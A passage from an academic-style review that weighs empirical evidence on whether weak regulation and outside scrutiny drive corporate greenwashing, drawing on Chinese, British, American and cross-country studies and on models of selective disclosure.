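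The largest source of incident data is RepRisk, a company that screens more than 100,000 public sources in 23 languages every day and deliberately excludes what companies publish about themselves. Software flags possible incidents and analysts check them. RepRisk classes an incident as greenwashing when it involves both misleading communication and an environmental problem, which is close to the 2011 definition. One research team extracted 15,039 cases of misleading communication from 2010 to 2021, of which 9,952 concerned the environment.

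Lublóy and colleagues think this approach has great promise, but the counts depend on how one searches. The EU's financial markets regulator found 257 controversies when it searched RepRisk's descriptions for the word "greenwashing", and 630 when its staff read and classified the descriptions.

Incident counts also depend on both how often firms mislead people and how often somebody notices. *Mapping the greenwashing research landscape* (Forliano, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) cites a RepRisk report that greenwashing incidents rose by 35 percent in 2023. Recorded incidents can rise even when greenwashing falls. Suppose firms make 100 false claims in one year and critics expose 10 of them. The next year firms make 80, and critics expose 20 percent, or 16. Recorded incidents have risen by 60 percent, while greenwashing has fallen by 20 percent. This makes it especially hard to test whether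 monitoring deters greenwashing, because better monitoring can increase recorded incidents even when it reduces greenwashing.

### Where the evidence comes from

Of the 111 studies, 52 cover Chinese firms, 20 cover American firms and 30 use global samples. Delmas and Burbano wrote mainly about American regulators, campaigners and consumers, but much of the later evidence comes from China, where the press and legal system are very different. Chinese results can still support the framework, since the mechanisms it describes are meant to be general, but they don't show how strongly those mechanisms operate elsewhere.

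About half of the studies combine environmental, social and governance scores instead of measuring environmental greenwashing on its own. A firm with clean factories and a badly run board could therefore count as a greenwasher. Lublóy and colleagues call this mixture highly problematic, partly because the goals can conflict. A new coal plant, for example, pollutes the air but may supply cheap electricity to people who need it.

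Forliano and colleagues studied the theories researchers use rather than their measures. They read in full 97 articles from well-ranked business and management journals. The dominant theories concern society and institutions, such as the idea that firms greenwash to appear legitimate to outsiders. This suggests that researchers have given the framework's external level more attention than the other two. It doesn't show that external causes matter more, because the imbalance may reflect the available data. Databases hold plenty of information about countries and companies but very little about the thinking of individual marketing managers.

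Delmas and Burbano's 2011 article has 902 citations, the most of any article in Forliano and colleagues' sample. Being cited often doesn't mean the framework's hypotheses have been tested, but some later authors have treated them as results. Forliano and colleagues themselves write that Delmas and Burbano "provide evidence" that greenwashing is more prevalent where oversight is weak, although the article has no data of its own.

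### What each kind of study can establish

Even a good measure of greenwashing doesn't show what caused it. Most studies in Lublóy's review that look for causes search for correlations in records of many companies, called panels when they follow the same firms for several years. Marquis and Toffel, for instance, found less selective disclosure among firms that list their shares on a foreign stock exchange. Foreign rules may have made these firms more open, as Marquis and Toffel argue, but firms that were already open may also have found it easier to list abroad.

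Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each firm with itself over time, which rules out any explanation that stays constant, such as the firm's nationality. It does not rule out a change that affects both things being compared. For example, a new chief executive might both list the company abroad and order fuller reporting. Company records also don't show intent. Marquis and Toffel acknowledge that they "cannot observe the motivations" behind what firms report, and that some selective disclosure may be accidental.

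A natural experiment gives stronger evidence. It uses an event that affects some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as a law that applies in one province but not another. Suppose the average greenwashing score falls from 0.30 to 0.20 where the law applies, and from 0.30 to 0.26 where it does not. The law's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −0.06. This estimate assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the law, which is more plausible if the scores moved together before it.

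Even a perfect natural experiment can give the wrong answer if the measure is poor. Suppose a law forces firms to publish more data. On the figures used above, a firm whose disclosure rises from 40 to 50 gains a full point on Yu, Luu and Chen's score. A researcher who compared it with firms the law didn't cover would conclude that the law had caused greenwashing, even though the firm had only obeyed it.

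Surveys can measure things that no database records, such as a company's ethical climate or whether its marketing and product staff talk to each other. Lublóy and colleagues excluded surveys because respondents may describe how things ought to be rather than how they are, and because people who greenwash have reason not to admit it. Results can also mislead when the same employee reports both the supposed cause and the effect. Employees who resent their company may describe its culture as selfish and its advertising as dishonest, and the two answers will correlate even if neither causes the other. Surveys are more convincing when the measure of greenwashing comes from a source other than the respondents.

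In a laboratory experiment, the researcher assigns treatments at random, so differences between large groups are unlikely to have any other cause. To test narrow decision framing directly, a researcher could ask people to play managers, prompt half of them to think about later consequences, and compare how many in each group choose a misleading claim. But a participant who risks a few dollars in an afternoon is in a very different position from an executive who works with lawyers and colleagues and has a career to protect. The experiment can show that a bias can change such a decision, but not how often it does in real companies.

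Some experiments study how audiences react to greenwashing. Forliano and colleagues describe one in which people were less willing to invest in companies that falsified information than in companies that disclosed it selectively. This is evidence about what a firm stands to gain or lose from a claim, but it doesn't show that firms respond to those incentives.

### Is successful greenwashing rare?

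Some management scholars doubt that greenwashing in the full sense happens often. By the full sense they mean that a company makes a false claim about its social or environmental conduct and gains a competitive advantage from it. For that to happen, they argue, five conditions have to hold together:

1. Consumers care about responsible conduct and will pay for it.
2. The company advertises its good conduct, and consumers notice.
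3. The company does not do what it advertises.
4. Consumers cannot check the claim, or do not bother to.
5. Consumers believe the claim without further evidence.

If each of the five conditions held half the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 3 percent of the time. Several of them look doubtful. In a 2005 Belgian survey, only 10 percent of consumers were willing to pay the usual 27 percent premium for Fair Trade coffee. In a 2010 survey, only 11 percent of consumers recalled hearing from any company about its social responsibility in the past year. People also say they distrust corporate claims.

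The conditions are not fully independent, though. People who care about the environment are probably more likely to notice a green advertisement and to pay more for the product. Some evidence also points the other way. In the 2010 survey, only 13 percent of consumers had looked for information about responsibility on a company's website, so a false claim may survive even when the facts are public. When researchers attached made-up ethical labels to hand towels in a New York department store, those towels outsold similar ones without labels. Shoppers may be more trusting when they buy than when they answer a survey.

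A stronger reply is that consumers are only one audience. The review that makes this argument excludes investors, employees and regulators to keep its scope manageable. A company gains a great deal if its green image helps it fend off a new law, even if no shopper ever sees its advertisements.

More important for the 2011 framework, Delmas and Burbano's definition of greenwashing does not require that it deceive anyone. A polluter that advertises its concern for the environment is greenwashing even if it fools nobody, and its managers may have expected the campaign to work. If such campaigns usually fail, the case that consumer demand rewards greenwashing would be weaker, but managers' over-optimism would be a more plausible explanation of why they try.

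## Does weak regulation lead firms to greenwash?

Delmas and Burbano call weak regulation the key driver of greenwashing, and base most of their case on the record of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC's powers covered only advertising for products and services. In 2011 no federal rule stopped a company from exaggerating its own environmental record, so the FTC could act against a misleading refrigerator label but not a misleading campaign about the manufacturer's general concern for the planet. The penalties were also mild. An advertiser that broke the law without intending to defraud anyone first received an order to stop. It risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison only if it ignored that order.

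Delmas and Burbano counted 37 FTC environmental cases from 1990 to 2000, none from then until 2009, and five in 2009. A Columbia Business School article, written when the FTC began investigating Volkswagen's diesel cars, reports 41 cases over the previous 20 years, all but two of them in the last six. If both counts are right, the FTC brought nearly all its 1990s cases in the first half of the decade, almost none from then until 2009, and six or seven a year after that.

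That is very few cases compared with the number of green claims. If the 2,219 products in TerraChoice's survey were the only ones in the country making green claims, and each of the FTC's five cases in 2009 concerned one of them, the chance of a case against any one product would be about 0.2 percent. A claim worth $2 million, as in the earlier example, would then be profitable unless getting caught cost the firm almost $900 million. Firms also risk lawsuits and bad publicity, but with odds this low, the FTC alone can hardly have deterred any firm that knew them.

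The FTC's record shows that enforcement was weak, but not that weak enforcement caused greenwashing. To show that, researchers would need a consistent measure of false claims from before, during and after the period of weak enforcement. TerraChoice's 2009 survey came at the end of that period.

Delmas and Burbano also argue that firms could not tell what the FTC would punish. Some cases were simple, such as the FTC's 1993 challenge to PerfectData for selling an aerosol cleaner as "ozone friendly" when it contained ozone-depleting chemicals. The 2009 case against Kmart was harder to foresee. Kmart called its disposable plates biodegradable, which may have been true in a compost heap. The FTC objected that such plates usually end up in landfills or incinerators, where they cannot biodegrade within a reasonably short time. It conceded that by this standard even a fruit or vegetable might not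 count as biodegradable.

Uncertainty about which claims are legal might encourage greenwashing, as Delmas and Burbano suggest, but it could also discourage it. A cautious firm that cannot tell which uses of "biodegradable" are legal may avoid the word, even for products that are biodegradable.

The rules also differed between countries, which complicated matters for multinational firms. Most developing countries had none. Canada published a guide in 2008 that required companies to support their environmental claims and discouraged vague words such as "green", and Canadian courts could punish misleading advertising with fines or prison. Australia, France and Norway could fine companies for breaching an international standard for environmental claims that was voluntary elsewhere. TerraChoice's 2009 survey found that outright false claims were about equally rare in the United States and Canada,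 but the Canadian guide was only months old, and many of the same brands sell in both countries.

### Three kinds of rule

The Volkswagen case involved two kinds of regulation. Volkswagen had fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cheated emissions tests, and it advertised its diesel cars as clean. The Environmental Protection Agency investigated the pollution, for which Volkswagen faced a possible bill of $18 billion, while the FTC investigated the advertising. A third kind of regulation requires firms to publish facts about themselves.

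Studies of "regulation" often merge the three, although they give a brown firm different reasons to talk or keep quiet.

| Rule | What the firm must do | Why greenwashing might fall | Why greenwashing might rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on pollution | Pollute less | The firm may become green | The firm wants to look clean before it is clean |
| Duty to disclose | Publish specified facts | Outsiders can check the firm's other claims | A compulsory report is one more place to flatter the firm |
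| Penalty for false claims | Avoid misleading people | Each false claim costs more | Firms may switch to vague claims that nobody can disprove |

Delmas and Burbano's argument is mainly about penalties for false claims, although they also recommend compulsory disclosure.

Limits on pollution can increase greenwashing. A firm that cannot yet meet a limit, or would rather not pay to meet it, has a new reason to persuade officials, banks and investors that it is making progress. This only works if they cannot easily check the firm's emissions. We should therefore expect pollution limits to increase greenwashing mainly where governments set strict limits but measure emissions badly.

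### China's 2015 law

The most useful test of pollution limits comes from China, where a rewritten Environmental Protection Law took effect in January 2015. According to *Strategic Reaction to Environmental Regulation* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2025), fines under the old law were fixed and so low that many polluters ignored them. The new law let fines accumulate daily without a ceiling and allowed officials to detain managers, including chief executives, for serious offences. It also gave local environmental authorities more power and required firms to disclose more.

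Researchers at Tongji University used the law as a natural experiment in *Does Environmental Protection Law Bring about Greenwashing?* (2024). They compared listed firms in 19 heavily polluting industries, which the law mainly targeted, with other listed firms from 2011 to 2020. The sample has 9,283 observations, each covering one firm for one year. They measured greenwashing with Yu, Luu and Chen's formula, using disclosure data from Bloomberg and performance data from a Chinese rating agency.

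After 2015, the heavy polluters' greenwashing score rose by 0.13 relative to the other firms' score. One point on this scale is one standard deviation of disclosure or performance, so the effect is modest. The researchers also examined disclosure and performance separately. Disclosure had risen, but the change in performance was too small to distinguish from zero. They concluded that the polluters had improved their communication but not their conduct.

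However, the law itself required heavy polluters to disclose more, which raises a firm's score on this formula even if the firm exaggerates nothing. The performance score also covers social matters and governance, so a real fall in pollution might barely change it.

Two other results fit the idea that firms talk instead of acting because acting is expensive. The law's effect on the score was larger for heavy polluters that received more government subsidies, and smaller for those with more ready assets relative to their short-term debts. The Tongji researchers argue that subsidized firms exaggerate to keep their subsidies, while firms with spare resources can afford to clean up. But subsidies might also come with reporting requirements, which would raise disclosure without any exaggeration.

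Gao and colleagues studied the same law and reached a more favorable conclusion about polluting firms. Using 13,711 firm-years from 2012 to 2018, they scored each firm's disclosure on six topics, including waste gas and wastewater. A firm earned two points for a topic if it gave monetary figures, one if it gave only a description and none if it disclosed nothing. Polluting firms' scores rose relative to other firms', and the increase lasted. Their green innovation also rose more than other firms', which suggests that they did more than change their disclosures, although more innovation does not necessarily mean lower emissions.

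They also found that polluters made their short-term profits look better by choosing when to record income and costs, and that firms under more pressure to perform did this more. This is some evidence that costly environmental rules lead firms to misrepresent their finances, but it doesn't show that the rules lead firms to exaggerate their environmental performance.

The two teams agree that polluters published more after 2015, but the Tongji team treats the extra disclosure as evidence of greenwashing and Gao and colleagues as evidence of openness. Neither team checked whether the disclosures were true.

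A related study by Peng, Anderson and colleagues, *Going green or greenwashing?*, supports the view that weak measurement is the deciding factor. They examined listed Chinese firms from 2009 to 2020, as the government extended its national network of air-quality monitors. Greenwashing rose in the short run, and they attribute the rise to limited monitoring and enforcement. On this account, firms saw that the government had begun to care about air quality before it could reliably tell which of them were polluting.

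### Making firms report their emissions

In 2013 the United Kingdom required listed companies to state their annual greenhouse gas emissions, but only as far as it is "practical" for them to get the information. *Nothing but the Truth?* (de Bettignies, Liu and Robinson, 2020) uses this loophole to explain how a disclosure rule can restrain exaggeration even when firms can still avoid publishing.

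In their model, a firm is either green or brown, and it first makes a claim about its type that nobody can check. The firm may then learn its emissions, and if it does, it can publish the figure or pretend not to have one. Green firms that have a figure publish it, and brown firms hide theirs. Customers must then decide how far to believe a firm that says it is green but gives no figure.

Suppose there are 50 green firms and 50 brown ones, and all claim to be green. If only a fifth of firms know their emissions, ten green firms publish them, and the other 40 stay silent along with the 50 brown ones. A silent firm then has a 44 percent chance of being green, so silence does it little harm. If four-fifths know their emissions, 40 green firms publish and ten stay silent, so the chance falls to 17 percent. The model also assumes that customers think worse of a brown firm that lied than of one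 that admitted being brown. Once silence becomes suspicious enough, some brown firms do better by not claiming to be green.

A firm that says nothing about its emissions may have no figures to report, an excuse that Lyon and Montgomery described. A law that makes most firms measure their emissions weakens that excuse.

De Bettignies and colleagues tested the model by comparing British firms with firms from 15 other European countries from 2005 to 2015. They measured environmental claims with Refinitiv's environmental score, which runs from 0 to 100 and relies on what firms report about themselves. After 2011, when firms could anticipate the law, British scores were about 5 points lower than if they had followed the trend in the other countries. Comparing each firm with itself over time reduces the estimate to 3.2 points. British firms' claims still grew, but more slowly than those of firms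 elsewhere.

A lower score could mean that British firms exaggerated less, or that they really did less for the environment than their continental rivals. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared British firms with each other. They treated firms that had often voluntarily reported emissions to the Carbon Disclosure Project before the law as the greener group. Scores fell more among the other firms, as we would expect if less green firms were dropping exaggerated claims, although a firm's willingness to report is only a rough guide to how green it is. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated the paper without peer review.

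*The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Reporting on Greenwashing* (Grewal, Richardson and Wang, 2022) studied the same law with a selective disclosure measure like Marquis and Toffel's and found that greenwashing declined. Compliance alone could produce part of that decline. If the cement maker from the previous section had published nothing and then reported its emissions because the law required it, its score would drop from zero to −0.80 even if its advertising stayed the same. The Chinese and British studies thus have opposite problems, because obeying a disclosure law raises one measure of greenwashing and lowers the other.

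In the United States, the EPA introduced its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program in 2010 and publishes the data it collects. Luu, Le and colleagues studied 2,731 listed American firms from 2007 to 2022 in *Does mandatory greenhouse gas emissions reporting program deter corporate greenwashing?* (2025). They found that greenwashing fell notably after the programme began. Unlike the Tongji researchers, they found that performance improved and that firms also made fewer inflated claims. The fall was greater among large and profitable firms. Delmas and Burbano had expected profitable firms to be better able to survive exposure, so this result doesn't support that part of their framework.

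The American programme's effect on emissions is less clear. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* reports that power plants covered by the programme cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7 percent. But companies that owned both covered and uncovered plants shifted emissions to the uncovered ones. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Link Between Mandatory Climate Reporting and Firms' Carbon Performance*, found that affected firms reduced their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) more than unaffected firms did, but found no such improvement in total emissions.

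These results matter for greenwashing because a firm can advertise the improvement it reports. A company that shifts generation to a plant the disclosure rule doesn't cover can then advertise its lower reported emissions, using a figure that is official and accurate. If the company's overall record is poor, this is still greenwashing under the 2011 definition.

### Fifty-three countries

The largest of these studies, *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* (Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict the British and American ones. It compared firms in 27 countries that made ESG disclosure compulsory with firms in 26 that had not, using 99,661 firm-years from 2007 to 2021 and incidents from RepRisk. Some of these incidents concerned social or governance claims, so the study covers more than greenwashing.

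In a typical year, critics caught 3.9 percent of firms in at least one misleading communication. A disclosure law raised that share by 1.1 percentage points. The annual number of incidents per firm rose by 0.058, or 73 percent of its average before the laws. Incidents in the two groups of countries followed similar trends until the laws took effect, which makes it more plausible that the laws caused the increase. The increase lasted about four years, after which the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

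Akyildirim and colleagues think the laws helped people catch misleading claims that firms would have made anyway. The increase was concentrated among large firms and firms that financial analysts follow, and in countries with effective governments, active campaigners and a free press. They argue that if the laws had led firms to mislead more, the increase should have been greatest where firms faced the least scrutiny.

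That argument is weaker than it looks, because the records include only the false claims that critics catch. Suppose large firms and small firms, as groups, each make 100 false claims, and critics catch 20 percent of those made by large firms and 1 percent of those made by small firms. The records then show 20 incidents for large firms and 1 for small firms. If both groups make 50 percent more false claims, those figures rise to 30 and 1.5. Large firms account for almost all of the recorded increase, even though both groups made the same number of false claims.

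A different test better supports their interpretation. Nine of the countries introduced environmental, social and governance reporting requirements in stages. When a law required reports on one subject, recorded incidents rose for the other two as well. A firm that must report its emissions has no obvious reason to start misleading people about its treatment of workers, but a journalist reading its new report may well look into both. The increase also appeared among firms that had already published sustainability reports voluntarily, so it did not come only from firms new to reporting.

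If better detection explains the increase in recorded incidents, greenwashing may still have fallen, which would fit the British and American results, or regulation may not have deterred it at all.

Other research suggests that disclosure rules change what firms do as well as what they say. Akyildirim and colleagues cite two studies in which European reporting requirements led firms to strengthen their social responsibility programmes and cut carbon emissions. *Countries' regulatory context and voluntary carbon disclosures* (Mateo-Márquez, González-González and Zamora-Ramírez, 2020) links stricter national climate rules with high-quality voluntary carbon reporting, but countries with strict rules differ from others in many ways, so the rules may not be the cause.

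### Penalties for false claims

None of these studies isolates the effect of penalties for misleading people, the rule that Delmas and Burbano stressed most. The 53-country study comes closest. Recorded incidents rose significantly after governments made disclosure compulsory but not after stock exchanges did, and governments can usually impose legal penalties. But those penalties enforce a duty to report and do not necessarily punish a false slogan in an advertisement. The study also found no significant difference between laws that every firm had to follow and laws that let a firm explain why it had not.

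The effect of penalties is hard to test because a national law usually covers every advertiser at once, leaving no similar group to compare. The gap in American law offers one possible way round this. The FTC's renewed activity in 2009 put firms at risk of penalties for false claims about their products, but not for general claims about the company. If penalties deter greenwashing, firms should have become more careful about product claims than about company claims. Some firms might instead have moved their exaggerations from product claims to company claims, and a study that counted only product claims would wrongly record this as a fall in greenwashing.

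Altiorem's *Reliability of sustainability claims* summarizes a review of 23 regulatory instruments that address misleading claims in 12 jurisdictions. The review sorts them into bans, disclosure requirements and guidance without legal force. Some governments use general consumer protection or competition law, while others have written rules specifically about greenwashing. Most countries apply their rules across the economy, though some have separate ones for industries such as textiles, electronics and food. The number of instruments is a poor measure of how strict a country is, because voluntary guidance and a ban with heavy fines would each count as one.

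Even if penalties reduce false claims, they may also deter some true ones, as the uncertainty over "biodegradable" could have done. To find out whether a law had worked, a regulator would therefore need to check a sample of claims against the facts before and after it took effect. If false claims fell from 40 to 20 while true ones stayed at 60, the law would have made advertising more accurate. If true claims also fell by half, to 30, the share of false claims would stay at 40%.

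The British evidence comes closest to such a check. Scores fell most among the firms that probably had most to hide, which suggests that claims became more accurate as well as more modest. But de Bettignies and colleagues inferred this from which firms' scores fell, and did not compare particular claims with the facts.

### How far the evidence supports the driver

Weak regulation probably encourages greenwashing, but the evidence supports a narrower claim than Delmas and Burbano proposed. The evidence is strongest for disclosure. Brown firms seem to exaggerate less when they have to measure their emissions and outsiders know that they have done so. The British and American studies both support this, although their measures are imperfect, and the rise in recorded incidents across 53 countries does not contradict them.

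The Chinese studies give some reason to think that strict limits on pollution, by contrast, encourage firms to say more about their environmental performance, especially while monitoring is poor. Stricter environmental law could therefore increase greenwashing, at least for a time. But the studies cannot separate exaggeration from reporting required by law.

The case for penalties rests mostly on the reasoning that they deter greenwashing and on how rarely the FTC used them. This is a good argument, but none of this research compares regulation with the other drivers, so the claim that regulation is the most important driver is still a hypothesis.

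## Do watchdogs, customers, investors and competitors restrain greenwashing or encourage it?

In Delmas and Burbano's framework, customers, investors and competitors encourage polluting firms to greenwash, while the threat of exposure by activists and journalists restrains them.

The same people can both encourage and restrain greenwashing, though. A fund manager who buys shares in companies with good environmental reports may also pay analysts to check those reports. The firm in the earlier example would gain $2 million from a claim and has a 10 percent chance of losing $30 million through exposure. Suppose investors' growing interest in the environment doubles the gain to $4 million. If their interest also raises the chance of exposure to 12 percent, the expected loss is $3.6 million and the claim is profitable. At 15 percent, the expected loss is $4.5 million and the firm stays silent.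 Whether investors' interest encourages or restrains greenwashing therefore depends on how much checking comes with it.

### The threat of an audit

Lyon and Maxwell's model of selective disclosure shows how the threat of exposure changes what a firm publishes. In the model, a firm has two activities, and each may turn out well or badly for the environment. Investors know how likely a good result is but not the actual results. The manager has some chance of learning each result, and she publishes whatever will raise the firm's share price most. She can withhold results but cannot invent them, because outsiders can verify anything she publishes.

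In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an activist investigates when a manager publishes one success and nothing about the firm's other activity. If the activist finds that the other activity failed and the manager knew, he starts a campaign, such as a boycott, that costs the firm money. He does not punish firms for failing or for disclosing nothing at all. Lyon and Maxwell based this rule on how real activists behaved. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for advertising its investments in renewable energy without mentioning its oil exploration. Exxon, which was openly sceptical about climate change, attracted less attention.

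The manager publishes any successes if she knows of no failures, and says nothing if she knows only of failures. Her decision is harder when she knows that one activity succeeded and the other failed. She can then publish both results, publish only the success, which is greenwashing, or publish nothing. Investors know that a firm reporting only a success may be hiding a failure, and they take this into account when they value the firm.

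The table applies the model to four invented firms in this position. A success adds $10 million to a firm's value and a failure adds nothing. The three columns before the last show each firm's value in millions of dollars, minus any expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. The last two rows repeat firms B and C with a higher expected penalty.

| Firm | Chance of success | Chance of learning a result | Expected penalty | Publish both | Publish only the success | Publish nothing | Choice |
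|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | $3 million | 10.0 | 9.0 | 2.2 | Both |
| B | 60% | 50% | $3 million | 10.0 | 11.3 | 8.6 | Greenwash |
| C | 60% | 20% | $3 million | 10.0 | 12.5 | 10.9 | Greenwash |
| D | 95% | 50% | $3 million | 10.0 | 16.5 | 17.5 | Silence |
| B | 60% | 50% | $10 million | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.6 | Both |
| C | 60% | 20% | $10 million | 10.0 | 6.0 | 10.9 | Silence |

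Investors expect firm A to fail, so it loses little by admitting a failure and gains a lot by proving a success. They expect firm D to succeed, so announcing a success gains it little and isn't worth the risk of a penalty. Firms B and C are in between. A success would improve investors' opinion of them and a failure would damage it, so they publish successes and hide failures. In this model, firms with middling prospects are therefore the most likely to greenwash. Firms with the worst prospects tend to be frank about a mixed record, but they say nothing when they have only failures to report.

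Raising the expected penalty to $10 million stops both B and C from greenwashing, but only B becomes more open. C's manager seldom knows how the firm's activities turned out, so investors attribute her silence to ignorance. B's manager knows more often, so investors suspect that her silence hides bad news. Lyon and Maxwell call firms like C "uninformed greens" and firms like B "informed browns", though the labels are a little misleading here because B and C are equally likely to succeed.

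Campaigns against greenwashing can therefore leave the public knowing less. Lyon and Maxwell advise activists to concentrate on firms that probably have poor records and know it. They also suggest that governments encourage firms to adopt environmental management systems, internal procedures that include measuring a firm's environmental effects. In the model, firms have no reason to adopt such a system on their own, because having one makes their silence look worse. De Bettignies and colleagues' model of the British emissions law relies on the same reasoning.

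The model omits outright lies and image advertising. Its activist follows a fixed rule, whereas real campaigners also attack companies for pollution they have admitted. If firm B expected that, it would have less reason to publish its failure and might stay silent too.

### Do dirtier firms disclose more selectively?

Marquis and Toffel tested whether scrutiny restrains selective disclosure, using 15,037 observations of 4,750 companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. A higher score on their measure means more selective disclosure.

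Earlier theory supported two conflicting predictions about how selectively heavy polluters would disclose their environmental impact. They have more to hide, but activists and journalists also watch them more closely. Marquis and Toffel expected scrutiny to have the larger effect, especially in countries with many environmental groups and strong civil liberties. They also expected companies with more exposure to other countries to disclose less selectively, because their managers would have absorbed international expectations of openness.

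The overall results compare firms one standard deviation apart on each factor, except foreign listing and foreign sales. For scale, one standard deviation of the selective disclosure score is 0.23.

| Factor | Overall difference in score | Larger fall among more damaging firms? |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental damage | 0.10 lower | Does not apply |
| More environmental groups per person in the home country | No clear difference | Yes |
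| Stronger civil liberties and political rights in the home country | No clear difference | Yes |
| Home country more connected to the rest of the world | 0.105 lower | Yes |
| Shares listed on a foreign exchange | 0.027 lower | Yes, in the published version |
| All sales abroad rather than none | 0.019 lower, but could be chance | Not tested |

More damaging firms disclosed less selectively, by a little under half a standard deviation. The difference was larger in countries with more environmental groups. A one-standard-deviation increase in damage was associated with a fall in selective disclosure of about 0.12 where the number of groups was one standard deviation above average, and about 0.09 where it was one standard deviation below. In their summary for Work in Progress, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou conclude that scrutiny "trumps the enticement to bolster reputations".

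The finding that polluters disclose less selectively under closer scrutiny is compatible with the 2011 framework, because Delmas and Burbano take a firm's poor performance as given and ask what leads it to present itself favorably. The finding also supports their view of monitoring, and it fits Lyon and Maxwell's firm A, which admits a failure because nobody expected better. But it conflicts with the common assumption that poor performers do most greenwashing, which *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) calls "a prevailing view".

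But scrutiny may explain less of the main result than Marquis and Toffel think. Their data provider estimated each firm's damage from its revenue in each industry, so two cement makers with the same revenue would get the same estimate even if one had much cleaner plants. A "more damaging" firm in this study is therefore in a dirtier industry, but may not pollute more than its rivals.

Dirty industries can also get low scores without any scrutiny, as in the earlier comparison of the cement maker and the food company. Marquis and Toffel's adjustment for industry may not remove this effect, because one of their categories combines cement with glass and stone.

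The differences between countries are better evidence for an effect of scrutiny, because cement makers operate both in countries with many environmental groups and in countries with few. But these differences are smaller, and countries with many groups also differ from the others in many other ways. The link with global connections was also no longer statistically significant when Marquis and Toffel handled missing data differently.

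Environmental groups made no clear difference to selective disclosure by the average firm. If they were associated with less of it among the dirtiest firms, they must have been associated with slightly more among the cleanest. One possible reason, suggested by Lyon and Maxwell's model, is that clean firms under pressure stop publishing, which would raise a typical firm's selective disclosure score to zero. But this probably explains little of any increase, because leaving out the silent firms barely changed the results.

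### Exaggeration and modesty among electric utilities

Research on American electric utilities avoids many of these problems because it compares what firms claimed with what they did. From 1994, utilities could report cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary register run by the US Department of Energy. They could report a single successful project and leave out the rest of the company. According to Lyon and Maxwell, between 1995 and 2003 the utilities that took part reported cuts while their actual emissions rose, and the utilities that stayed out reduced theirs.

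Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, examined 54 of the participating utilities over the same years. They calculated each firm's actual emissions from the fuel it burned, which it had to report to a federal regulator and could face penalties for misstating. They then measured how far its claims departed from the facts:

Gap = (reported reduction − actual reduction) ÷ reported reduction

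A utility that reports cutting its emissions by 100,000 tons has a gap of 0.6 if it really cut 40,000 tons, and 1.5 if its emissions rose by 50,000 tons. If it cut 150,000 tons, its gap is −0.5 because it understated its cut. Kim and Lyon call this "brownwash", and they found that many utilities did it.

Growing utilities were more likely to exaggerate. Kim and Lyon argue that this is because utilities need permits to expand, and regulators treat companies more favourably when they join voluntary environmental programmes. The audience for greenwashing can therefore include the officials who enforce environmental law.

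Deregulation had the opposite effect, leading some utilities, especially those with low profits, to play down their environmental projects. State regulators had allowed utilities a set return on their investments. Once deregulation removed that protection, managers had to worry more about shareholders, who might see such projects as a waste of money.

Kim and Lyon also measured outside scrutiny, using Sierra Club membership, politicians' voting records on the environment, and the number of enforcement actions in each state. Scrutiny weakened the effects of both growth and profits, so firms overstated and understated their environmental performance less. Lyon told the University of Michigan in *Brownwashing* that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely."

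This also explains why a study can miss the effect of watchdogs. If scrutiny makes boastful firms more modest and modest firms more open, the two changes may cancel out in the average. Kim and Lyon therefore looked at how scrutiny altered the effects of growth and profits, and did not expect it to change the average gap.

The evidence that monitoring restrains greenwashing is fairly good, although these utilities are a small group from one industry and had all chosen to join the register. In earlier work, Kim and Lyon also found that utilities headquartered in states with a higher density of Sierra Club members were less likely to join at all, which supports the same conclusion.

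Monitoring has not been enough to stop greenwashing, however. Lyon told Princeton Alumni Weekly, in *Lyon studies how major companies disclose information to the public*, that media interest in greenwashing had exploded because greenwashing itself had. He had expected it to decline a decade earlier. This is his impression, not a measurement, but his own work had given him reason to expect that scrutiny would help.

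### Investors

*Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) notes that investors now use environmental measures to value companies, although environmental reports follow looser standards than financial ones and let managers choose their wording. Investors may also penalize firms that reveal a poor record, according to research cited in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*. Both points support the framework, because they give a brown firm a reason to advertise what it does well and hide the rest.

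Good environmental news does not always raise a company's share price, though. Kim and Lyon cite research finding that announcing voluntary emissions cuts lowered companies' share prices by an average of 0.95 percent. Another team found a fall of about 1 percent when firms announced cuts in greenhouse gases or joined a voluntary climate programme. In China, privately owned firms' share prices fell by about 0.8 percent when the firms received a green company award.

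The likely explanation is that shareholders expected these activities to cost more than they would earn. If so, they should prefer a firm that talks about the environment without spending anything to one that makes real improvements. But shareholders often can't tell the two apart, so an empty claim may hurt the share price as much as a true one. These studies date from 2013 or earlier, and shareholders' reactions may have changed as more funds consider environmental records.

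Investors also check what companies say. *Environmental policy and stakeholder engagement* (Keresztúri, Berlinger and Lublóy, 2024) studied 1,218 large and medium-sized companies in 23 developed countries from 2008 to 2020. It counted a company as greenwashing if its environmental rating improved while it was responsible for severe environmental damage, such as a release of hazardous material. It included only cases where a court or regulator had established the company's responsibility.

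By this test, about 7 percent of all the companies and more than 40 percent of the energy companies greenwashed at least once. Companies that attracted more attention from investors or had more independent directors were significantly less likely to do so. Keresztúri and colleagues measured investors' influence using factors such as how many analysts followed a company and how easily investors could trade its shares. Akyildirim and colleagues' 53-country study somewhat supports the idea that analysts act as watchdogs, since disclosure laws led to more recorded incidents among the firms that analysts followed.

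A company can fail Keresztúri and colleagues' test only if it has caused serious damage, so anything that prevents accidents will also appear to prevent greenwashing. If investors' attention makes a refinery safer, its greenwashing score will improve even if its reports exaggerate as much as before.

Shareholders can also demand information directly. Lyon and Maxwell cite research on the Carbon Disclosure Project, which asks companies, on behalf of large investors, to report their emissions. The research found that shareholder resolutions were more effective at getting firms to respond in industries such as oil and transport than elsewhere. This fits the model's prediction that pressure makes brown firms more open, although firms can still answer the questionnaire selectively.

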